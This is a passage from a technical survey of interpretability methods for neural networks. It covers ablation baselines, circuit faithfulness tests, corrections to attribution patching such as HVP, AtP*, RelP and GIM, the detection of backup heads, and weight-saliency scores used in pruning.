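For some components, zero is also the normal inactive value. A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so later layers often received that value during training. Sparse features, which are directions in activation space extracted so that only a few are active on any input, are also usually zero. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, with a value of 10, its mean is 0.1. When it is active, its scores against zero and against the mean therefore differ by only 1%. The objection that zero is arbitrary is weak for these components, but it still applies to attention heads and whole MLP layers, whose outputs are rarely near zero.

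Training can be designed to create such a resting state. Li and Janson mention dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that later layers learn to treat zero as "no information". They don't recommend it for this purpose, because a model trained with dropout spreads its computation over many redundant components, which makes its behaviour harder to locate.

### Searching for the least harmful constant

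Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value causes by supplying wrong or inconsistent information. Only deletion measures how much the model relied on the component.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1. Under a loss based on the KL divergence, the loss is about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second. The inserted activation is one the component normally produces, so keeping activations within their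 usual range does not prevent spoofing.

Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over inputs x

In this formula, M(x) is the full model's output and M(x, a) is its output when the component is fixed at a. The loss L measures the distance between these two outputs, and Li and Janson use the KL divergence for it. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

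No total ablation can give a lower expected loss than the constant a*. A total ablation draws its replacement value independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants. That average cannot be lower than the loss from a*, which is by definition the lowest of any constant. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above this minimum under zero, mean or resample ablation comes from spoofing.

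The mean is optimal when the model's output is linear in the activation, the slope does not depend on the activation, and the loss is the squared error. The capped network does not meet these conditions, and the mean is not optimal there. A contributes 5 to M on the clean input and 4 on the corrupted input. Fixing A at its mean of 2.5 makes it contribute 5 on both, so the squared errors are 0 and 1 and their average is 0.5. Fixing A at 2.25 makes it contribute 4.5 on both, which reduces the average squared error to 0.25.

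Li and Janson compared six replacements on indirect object identification, applying each to all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. The third column below gives optimal ablation's loss as a share of each other method's loss, for the median component.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
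| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

The optimal constant is chosen to minimise the loss, so its low losses are less informative than the last column. There, the ranking under zero ablation agrees only moderately with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, so the reordering in the small network also happens in a real model. The optimal constant comes closest to the counterfactual ranking without needing matched prompts. This is an advantage only if the counterfactual ranking is a good standard, which Li and Janson assume on the grounds that matched prompts cause little spoofing.

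They also searched for circuits under each rule. When they kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also did much better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other rules, even circuits with fewer edges had losses 84–85% lower than the manual one. If the manual circuit does contain the important parts, much of its apparent failure under the other rules was due to spoofing.

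Optimal ablation also separated a few layers influential in factual recall in GPT-2 XL from the rest more clearly than adding noise did. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant, then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. The best group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, against at most 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, against 7.0% with noise.

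Li and Janson concede that optimising the replacement constant may bring out a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task, so that a circuit passes the test by working in a way the full model never does. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many unused mechanisms.

Li and Janson's results do not transfer directly to attribution scores either. Every component has a first-order score of zero under the KL divergence, so a researcher would have to combine a* with another metric, such as the logit difference. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are ablated, so Li and Janson rule out optimal ablation for searches that test or score edges one at a time.

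### When the test uses a different baseline

Faithfulness tests, which ablate everything outside the circuit, need a baseline too. In 2024 Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated components or edges, and in which tokens they ablated at.

The differences were large enough to change the conclusion about a circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues varied the procedure, some results rose above 100% and others fell below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Ablating edges instead of components raised the percentage, while ablating every token position lowered it. Faithfulness also rose steadily as more prompts were used to compute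 the mean. An average near 100% could also hide scores far above and far below 100% on individual prompts.

García-Carrasco and colleagues measured how the baseline affects the size of the circuit. They went through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first, ablated one component at a time, and deleted it permanently if the model's predictions barely changed. The task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the model, not counting the embeddings, before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving only two attention heads and the MLPs. When they also let the method delete MLPs, mean ablation removed 66% of the model with 83.6% accuracy.

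They attribute the larger models under zero ablation to later components receiving inputs outside their normal range. Another possible explanation is that the task needs some of the constants, for example to establish that a capital letter comes next. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because mean ablation restores every constant, whether the task needs it or it only keeps the inputs to later layers in their normal range. Under either explanation, a component may survive pruning with zero ablation only because of its constant output.

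Two studies from 2026 tested circuits under a rule other than the one that produced them. Senthil Kumar trains adapters, small sets of weights added to a model, so that a behaviour runs through as few edges as possible. Every closed edge carries its activation from a matched corrupted prompt. In one task, the model completes a Python function's documentation with the right one of four argument names.

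Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B had zero accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing. A 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92%. The first two circuits keep about 2% and 3% of their models' edges, and the third keeps about 6%. Three circuits are too few to establish a pattern, but Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from models without the extra training when those circuits left out a comparable share of edges. The circuits that stayed accurate under other ablation rules generally kept most of the graph.

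This makes sense because in a circuit with 2% of the edges, the other 98% carry values from the baseline. The corrupted prompt in this task changes the argument names but keeps the shape of the function, so those edges can still carry information about each argument's position. An average over many prompts may blur that information. In that case, the small circuit is sufficient only together with a matched prompt, which is a narrower claim than saying it performs the task alone.

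Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) studied circuits that classify a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They found the circuits with Indonesian examples and tested them on Indonesian and four related languages. Their method scores each attention head by how much its deviation from its mean output favours the correct label. As a control, they used the same number of heads with scores near zero. The table gives averages over the five languages for Llama-3.2-3B, where each set had about 52 of the 672 heads. Faithfulness is the share of accuracy that remains when only the chosen heads stay active, and knockout is the share lost when only the chosen heads are ablated.

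| Heads | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Knockout, mean ablation | Knockout, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 90.9% | 64.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Scores near zero | 62.1% | 69.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit is far more faithful than the control. Under zero ablation, the control is more faithful, and in one language, Buginese, it keeps 93% of the accuracy while the circuit keeps 59%. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit is more faithful under both rules. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that the control scores high because of redundancy, or because the ablation removes heads that interfere with the task.

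Another possible reason is that the two baselines treat constant outputs differently. A head that outputs nearly the same vector for every text stays close to its mean, so its score is near zero. Mean ablation has little effect on such a head because it keeps the constant vector. Zero ablation removes that vector, which the later layers may depend on when more than 90% of the heads are silenced. The mean-ablation test also favored the circuit because Nur'aini and colleagues had used mean ablation to decide which heads to prune from it.

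The knockout results vary less, and the circuit is well ahead under both rules. A knockout removes about 8% of the heads, whereas the faithfulness test removes the other 92%, so the knockout result depends much less on the replacement value. A test of a ranking by attribution scores should therefore use the same baseline as the scores. A ranking against corrupted prompts that fails under zero ablation may still be correct about what differs between the prompts.

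## How wrong can a first-order score be, and what corrects it?

An attribution score differs from the exact effect of a patch whenever M is not linear between the clean activation and the baseline value.

### The term that the straight line leaves out

Let δ be the patch, which is the baseline value minus the clean activation, and let g be the gradient of M at the clean activation. Zhang and Wang extend the earlier Taylor expansion by one term:

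exact effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation's entries. The product δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope of M changes in the direction of the patch. The attribution score is g · δ, so its error is the sum of the other two terms. If the second derivatives change at a rate of at most L along the patch, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch.

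The score grows in proportion to the size of the patch, but the quadratic term grows with the square of that size. Doubling the patch therefore doubles the score and quadruples the quadratic error, so that error doubles relative to the score. In the small network, suppose the metric squares A, so that M = A² − B + C. On the clean input, A is 3, the gradient with respect to A is 6, and the second derivative is 2.

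| Value that replaces A | Patch | Score | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (corrupted input) | −1 | −6 | −5 | 1 |
| 0 | −3 | −18 | −9 | 9 |

The error equals the quadratic term, ½ × 2 × δ², which is 1 in the first row and 9 in the second. The patch to zero is three times as long as the other patch, and its error is 50% of the score, compared with 17% for the shorter one.

In real models too, scores against zero usually have larger errors than scores against activations from another prompt. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 13.2% against zero and 4.9% against activations from another prompt. The error against zero was also larger in three of their four other comparisons, but by only 1 to 2 percentage points. In the fourth, Pythia-410M on the same task, it was smaller (9.4% versus 13.3%).

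The error also depends on whether the researcher scores a neuron's weighted sum or its output. Swapping either one has the same true effect, because the weighted sum determines the output. But a score for the weighted sum also approximates the neuron's activation function with a straight line. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for weighted sums and 4.3% for outputs. Kramár and colleagues score neurons at their outputs for this reason.

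### Adding the curvature back

The obvious correction is to add the quadratic term to the score, which doesn't require computing the whole matrix H. One backward pass gives g, and a second backward pass through the dot product of g and δ gives the vector Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ and δ. Zhang and Wang call this the HVP correction, for Hessian-vector product. In the network that squares A, it changes the scores from −6 to −5 and from −18 to −9, which are the exact values.

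The same quantity can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

R is the size of the correction divided by the size of the attribution score, so it equals 0.17 and 0.5 in the two rows above. When R is far below 1, the attribution score is probably accurate. When R is near 1, the curvature could double the score or cancel it. Researchers can compute R without an exact patch, so they can score every component by attribution patching and correct only those whose R is above a threshold.

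Zhang and Wang tested this on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Flagging every estimate with R above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of the flagged ones were that far off. The ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher R than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.70 overall, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It rose above 0.97 when they left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects, so the false alarms come mostly from components that hardly matter. On GPT-2 small, correcting only the components with R above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

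The correction needs to account for the curvature of everything between the neuron and the output. Using only the local curvature, that of the neuron's own activation function, would take less compute but does not work. Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature led to errors above 750%, far larger than with no correction.

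If a patch is long, the curvature at its start may differ greatly from the curvature along the rest of it. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, computes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. This shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². The method resembles EAP-IG's averaging over blended inputs, except that only one component changes while the others keep their clean values.

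The main test compares the corrected scores with exact patching on the five heads with the largest true effects. The error is the average distance from the true effect, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The metric M is the log-probability of the correct next token. In the indirect object identification task, the corrupted prompt swaps a name, and in the other two tasks it has a random word at one position. In the greater-than task, the model completes a year that must come after an earlier one.

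| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
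| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

On indirect object identification, five steps remove about 80% of the error in the first three models. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, because the patches are so long that the quadratic term overshoots. Five steps bring the error back down, but only to about 4 points below that of the uncorrected score.

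The factual recall results are poor at every model size, and using too few steps does not seem to be the reason. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time. The average gradient along a patch, multiplied by the patch, equals the exact effect, so the method's error should vanish as the number of steps grows. Yet with ten steps, the error on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B was still 40.57%, almost the same as with the five-step correction. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the error was 18.47% with 35 steps. Unless M changes very abruptly along these paths, something other than the first-order approximation must account for part of the remaining error.

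In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 enough to move it far down the ranking. By exact patching, the head's effect on indirect object identification has a size of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gives 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The correction raises the overlap with the true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%. It helps only a few heads near the cut-off, and the rank correlation with the true ranking hardly changes, from 0.568 to 0.567.

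The correction takes little compute if one product covers all components at once. Zhang and Wang report 2.2 seconds per prompt for Pythia-410M, against 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. For Llama-3.1-8B, running integrated gradients head by head would take about 25 days on one GPU for each task. But when every component's patch enters the same product, the result for one head also includes its interactions with all the other patched heads, which are not part of the effect of patching that head alone. Separate products avoid this but take more compute. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* describes another method, which gives the patches random signs and averages several products so that the interactions tend to cancel.

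### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Correcting for curvature at the clean activation doesn't fix the estimate when M is flat there and steep further along. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, which turns raw attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. When only one position's raw score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends. If the raw score relative to the other positions is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. Suppose the corrupted input lowers this relative score to −6. The weight falls by 0.995, but the first-order estimate of the fall is 0.03, about 34 times too small. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to only 0.21. The reliability score is about 6, so it would at least flag the problem.

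Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low in Pythia-12B were queries and keys with this problem. Their improved method, AtP*, computes the softmax exactly. It recomputes the attention weights from the corrupted query and the clean keys, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of M with respect to them. It treats each corrupted key in the same way. It still uses a straight-line approximation for everything after the softmax. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

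AtP* also addresses a second failure, which occurs when a component's effects through different routes nearly cancel, so that a modest error in one of them can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose patching a head lowers M by 5 directly but raises it by 4.5 through a later layer, so the true effect is −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes −5 + 4.95 = −0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

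The remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It adds up the absolute scores and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer gives a score of 5, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.05. The result is 5.5 / 11 = 0.5. It matches the true size exactly only by coincidence, but the head no longer disappears from the ranking.

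GradDrop multiplies the number of backward passes by roughly the number of layers. It helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they suggest only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

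Both changes are meant to catch important components that get a low score. Giving an unimportant component a high score is a less serious mistake for Kramár and colleagues, because they then patch the top-ranked components to measure their exact effects, which exposes any that do not belong. To check for missed components, they patch random subsets of the rest and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the ranking has missed.

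### Normalisation and the rules of RelP

Rescaling the residual stream is another source of error. For example, a model might divide a two-entry stream by its length, where the clean stream is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 1). Both already have length 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged and the true change is (−1, +1). At (1, 0), however, a small change in the first entry only changes the vector's length, which normalisation undoes. The gradient for the first entry is therefore zero, and the linear estimate of the change is (0, +1), which misses the drop in the first entry.

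Holding the divisor constant in the backward pass, as Nanda does for edge scores, gives the right answer, (−1, +1). This correction matters most for large patches, such as replacing the whole residual stream. When a patch barely changes the stream, the ordinary gradient is accurate, and holding the divisor constant is only an approximation.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine this rule with others from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. RelP multiplies the same difference in activations as attribution patching, but by a coefficient from a modified backward pass:

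- At normalisation layers, it holds the divisor constant.
- At activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, it holds that factor constant.
- Where an MLP multiplies two signals together, as in the Qwen and Gemma models, it halves the gradient.
- At linear layers, it uses the ordinary gradient.

The second rule replaces the slope at x with the function's output divided by its input. This ratio is the average slope between zero and x, so the rule is exact at that step if the patch sets x to zero and approximate for any other patch.

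RelP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. The table shows correlations with the exact effects.

| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 small | RelP | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
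| GPT-2 large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 large | RelP | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2-7B | RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

RelP improves on attribution patching most for MLP outputs, where attribution patching scores in GPT-2 large have almost no relation to the exact effects. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, attribution patching did slightly better than RelP. Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, remains difficult for both methods. Correlation doesn't show whether the scores are the right size, since halving every score would leave it unchanged. The test covers only whole-layer outputs, so it doesn't show how well RelP would work on single heads.

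### GIM and the difference between heads and edges

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM (gradient interaction modifications), a related set of changes for edge attribution patching. GIM also holds the normalisation divisor constant. It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads attention more evenly over positions. Reducing the attention to one position shifts it to others, which can hide the first position's importance, and more even weights reduce this cancellation in the gradient. GIM also divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two signals: query by key, attention weight by value, and the two signals in a gated MLP.

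The halving makes sense for dividing credit. If a network multiplies x by y, setting both to zero removes xy from the result. But each signal times its gradient is xy, so the two scores add up to 2xy, and halving them corrects the total. Halving is wrong for patching x alone, because the halved gradient then predicts only half of the change in the product.

GIM is designed to find sets of edges that together preserve a behaviour, but Zhang and Wang tested how well it estimates the effect of each head separately. On the five most important heads, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24.4% of the true top five heads, while attribution patching found 46.2%.

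In another comparison, which covered all heads in Pythia-410M on 20 prompts, the error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for the one-step HVP correction. So GIM can improve the estimate for a typical head while distorting the estimates for the few largest ones. Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM only by its change to the softmax, so it is unclear how much the halving contributes to these results. A method that is inaccurate on single heads may still find good circuits of edges, because a circuit test removes many edges together.

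### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

The methods so far derive a correction from the network's mathematics. Zhang and Wang, with Minxing Zheng, later took an empirical approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly, measures the errors in their scores, and uses those errors to adjust the scores of the other components. It relies on two regularities. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, and across prompts of one task, the same component tends to have similar errors.

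For a single prompt, Guided-AP sorts the components into eight groups by the size of their scores and draws a small sample from each. It measures the sampled components exactly by patching them, takes the median error and adds it to every unmeasured score. It then spends the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest scores. In a test on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error was 17% lower on indirect object identification, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement than when the same computing time went entirely to measuring the components with the largest scores.

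The sample of neurons used to compute the shift has to be representative. Using the neurons with the largest scores instead nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks. The correction makes the scores more accurate on average, but it does little to improve the top of the ranking, because the scores identified nearly all of the ten most important neurons with or without it.

Guided-AP estimates the average error in each component's score on earlier prompts and adds it to the component's average score on new prompts. For factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this correction cut the error of the average scores by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Averaging the exact measurements from the earlier prompts gave 6 to 15 times more error than using those measurements to correct the scores.

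On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%, probably because the researchers had measured each component mainly on prompts where its score was large, so the errors they saw were not typical. The measurements also take so much compute that, where the method helps at all, it is worthwhile only in long analyses, of 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter ones, it is better to use the compute to measure the components with the largest scores directly.

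### Backup components that exact scores miss

A perfect estimate of exact patching would still miss some important components. For example, suppose a network has M = q + b − qb, where q and b are both 1 on the clean input, so M is 1. Setting either q or b to zero leaves M at 1, but setting both to zero reduces M to zero. Each component alone therefore has an exact effect of zero, a gradient of zero and no curvature of its own, just like a component that is not connected to M. Their importance comes from the product qb, which matters only when both change.

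Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Real models contain such backups. When a component stops working, later ones can take over its role. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect.

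Removing the three Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small does little damage because backup heads compensate. When Gong and colleagues set the Name Movers to zero, eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified raised their direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68, and the total fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Scoring heads one at a time therefore underestimates both groups, the Name Movers because the backups compensate for them and the backups because they contribute little while the Name Movers are active.

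Conditional co-ablation looks for backups by measuring every candidate twice:

score of u = size of u's effect after removing S − size of u's effect with S in place

The researcher chooses a set of components S, here the three Name Mover Heads. The size of an effect is the squared change in the logits, weighted toward likely tokens and excluding any shift that all tokens share. A head whose effect is the same size with and without S scores zero, and a backup head scores high because its effect grows when S is removed. Scoring the remaining 141 heads takes 283 forward passes in addition to the clean one.

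Gong and colleagues tested how well the ranking separates the eight known backups from the other heads. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| What replaces the activation | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from another input | 0.691 | 0.961 |
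| Random value with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Scoring the heads a second time, after removing the Name Movers, matters far more than the choice of baseline or the accuracy of the estimate. In the intact model, attribution patching reached 0.650 and GradDrop 0.665, both slightly better than exact ablation to zero. Using only the scores from after the removal raised attribution patching to 0.767. Subtracting the intact scores from these raised attribution patching to 0.911 and GradDrop to 0.938. A researcher can therefore keep the speed of gradients by computing the scores with and without the suspected components and taking the difference.

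To check that the eight top-ranked heads do the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers again and froze those eight at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups (AUC 0.40), so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

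Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the Name Movers did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93, without removing anything. This does not contradict the proof, which covers scores computed for each component separately, but it means that activity in the intact model can help identify backups. Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests on several kinds of heads, the average rank correlation between the conditional score and the repair that a head actually performed was 0.123.

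The method also requires knowing the set S in advance. The Name Movers in GPT-2 small were already known, but for a new behaviour the researcher would first have to find the main components with an ordinary score, which may underestimate them because their backups compensate.

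## How do pruning methods score a single weight?

A pruning method has to predict how removing each weight would change a network's behavior. Measuring this exactly takes one run per weight, and a language model can have billions of weights. Since the 1980s, pruning researchers have therefore used the same kind of estimate as attribution patching.

### Deleting one weight

Let w be the trained value of a weight and g the gradient of M with respect to it. The first-order estimate behind the attribution score also works for deleting a weight, with w in place of the clean activation and zero as the baseline value:

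predicted change in M = (0 − w) · g = −w · g

Weight saliency, w · g, is the negative of this prediction. Ranking weights by w · g compares each weight with a baseline of zero, which means no connection at all. This baseline is easy to overlook because it drops out of the product. The corrupted input can't provide a different baseline, since a weight has the same value on every input.

The table applies this to the small network on the clean input (2, 1), where M = 2A − B + C = 9. Each weight's gradient is its unit's coefficient in M times the input that the weight multiplies.

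| Weight | Value | Gradient of M | Predicted change in M | True change in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from x₁ | 1 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| A, from x₂ | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| B, from x₁ | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B, from x₂ | 3 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| C, from x₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, from x₂ | 4 | 1 | −4 | −4 |

Only the prediction for B's weight of 3 is wrong. B's sum is 1 on this input, so B subtracts 1 from M. Without the weight of 3, the sum is −2. On the straight line, B would output −2, which would add 2 to M instead of subtracting 1, a change of +3. But the ReLU turns −2 into 0, so M rises by only 1.

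The product w · g has an advantage over w or g alone. If we double A's two incoming weights and halve A's factor in M, the network still computes the same M on every input. Each weight's gradient halves, so w · g also stays the same, while w and g change. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, show that w · g equals the gradient with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size, so it measures the response to a relative change. A's first weight has a saliency of 4, so shrinking it by 1% lowers M by 0.04.

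### Gates on units and connections

Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, scored units rather than weights. They gave each unit a gate α that multiplies its output, so the unit works normally at α = 1 and disappears at α = 0. With E as the error on the training data, they defined the unit's relevance and approximated it as follows:

relevance = E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α, with the derivative taken at α = 1

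By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α is the unit's activation times the gradient of E with respect to that activation. The relevance is therefore an attribution score with a zero baseline and E as the metric. Mozer and Smolensky used it decades before circuit analysis did. They also pointed out that the same gates could go on single connections, where each gate multiplies a weight and the score becomes −w · ∂E/∂w.

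Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, put a gate on every connection and pruned the network before training it. Their score is the absolute value of the derivative, divided by the total over all connections:

SNIP score = |w · ∂L/∂w| / (sum of the same quantity over all weights)

L is the loss on one batch of training examples, 100 or 128 in most of Lee and colleagues' experiments. The division doesn't affect the ranking. They take the absolute value because a connection that raises the loss in an untrained network may lower it after training, so they want to keep any connection with a strong influence. They say the gate measures a connection's importance independently of its weight, but the formula still contains w, and a weight near zero gets a score near zero unless its gradient is very large.

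Absolute saliency, like absolute attribution scores, ranks helpful and harmful parts together. In the table above, B's weight of 3, which lowers M, has a larger absolute saliency than A's second weight, which raises M. Even so, circuit researchers began using the score fairly early. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applied it to image-recognition networks to find the weights that preserve a chosen feature.

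### Why Optimal Brain Damage uses the second derivative

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, define a weight's saliency as the exact change in the training loss when the weight is set to zero and kept there. They then expand the loss to second order. If δₖ is the change in weight k, gₖ its gradient and hⱼₖ the second derivative with respect to weights j and k, then

change in loss ≈ Σ gₖδₖ + ½ Σ hₖₖδₖ² + ½ Σ hⱼₖδⱼδₖ, where the last sum runs over pairs with j ≠ k

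They drop the first sum, which is the only part that weight saliency in the sense of w · g uses. Their reason is that they prune after training has converged. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient over the training data is zero for every weight, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. They also drop the last sum, which assumes that deletions don't interact. Deleting weight k means δₖ = −wₖ, so the score is

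Optimal Brain Damage score = ½ hₖₖwₖ²

Computing these second derivatives takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

In the small network, the second derivative can show that a weight matters even when the loss gradient is zero. Suppose the training data consists only of the clean input, the target for M is 9, and the loss is ½(M − 9)². The network already outputs 9, so the loss and all its gradients are zero, and a first-order score is zero for every weight. The second derivative of this loss with respect to a weight is the square of M's gradient, so A's first weight scores ½ × 4² × 1² = 8. Deleting that weight lowers M to 5 and raises the loss to ½ × (5 − 9)² = 8, matching the score. B's weight of 3 scores 4.5, but deleting it raises the loss by only 0.5. Like the first-order score, the second-derivative score doesn't account for the ReLU switching off.

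Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 free parameters. Deleting the parameters with the lowest scores first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest parameters first. The sum of the deleted parameters' scores predicted the increase in loss well for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the loss rose faster than predicted because the neglected interactions and higher-order terms grew. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no drop in performance.

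In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, published soon after, Babak Hassibi and David Stork object to the assumption that deletions don't interact. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, scores a weight by w² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the full matrix of second derivatives. This score is the predicted rise in the loss if the weight is deleted and the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate. The method is usually impractical for a large network because the matrix has a row and a column for every weight.

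### What weight decay does to the average

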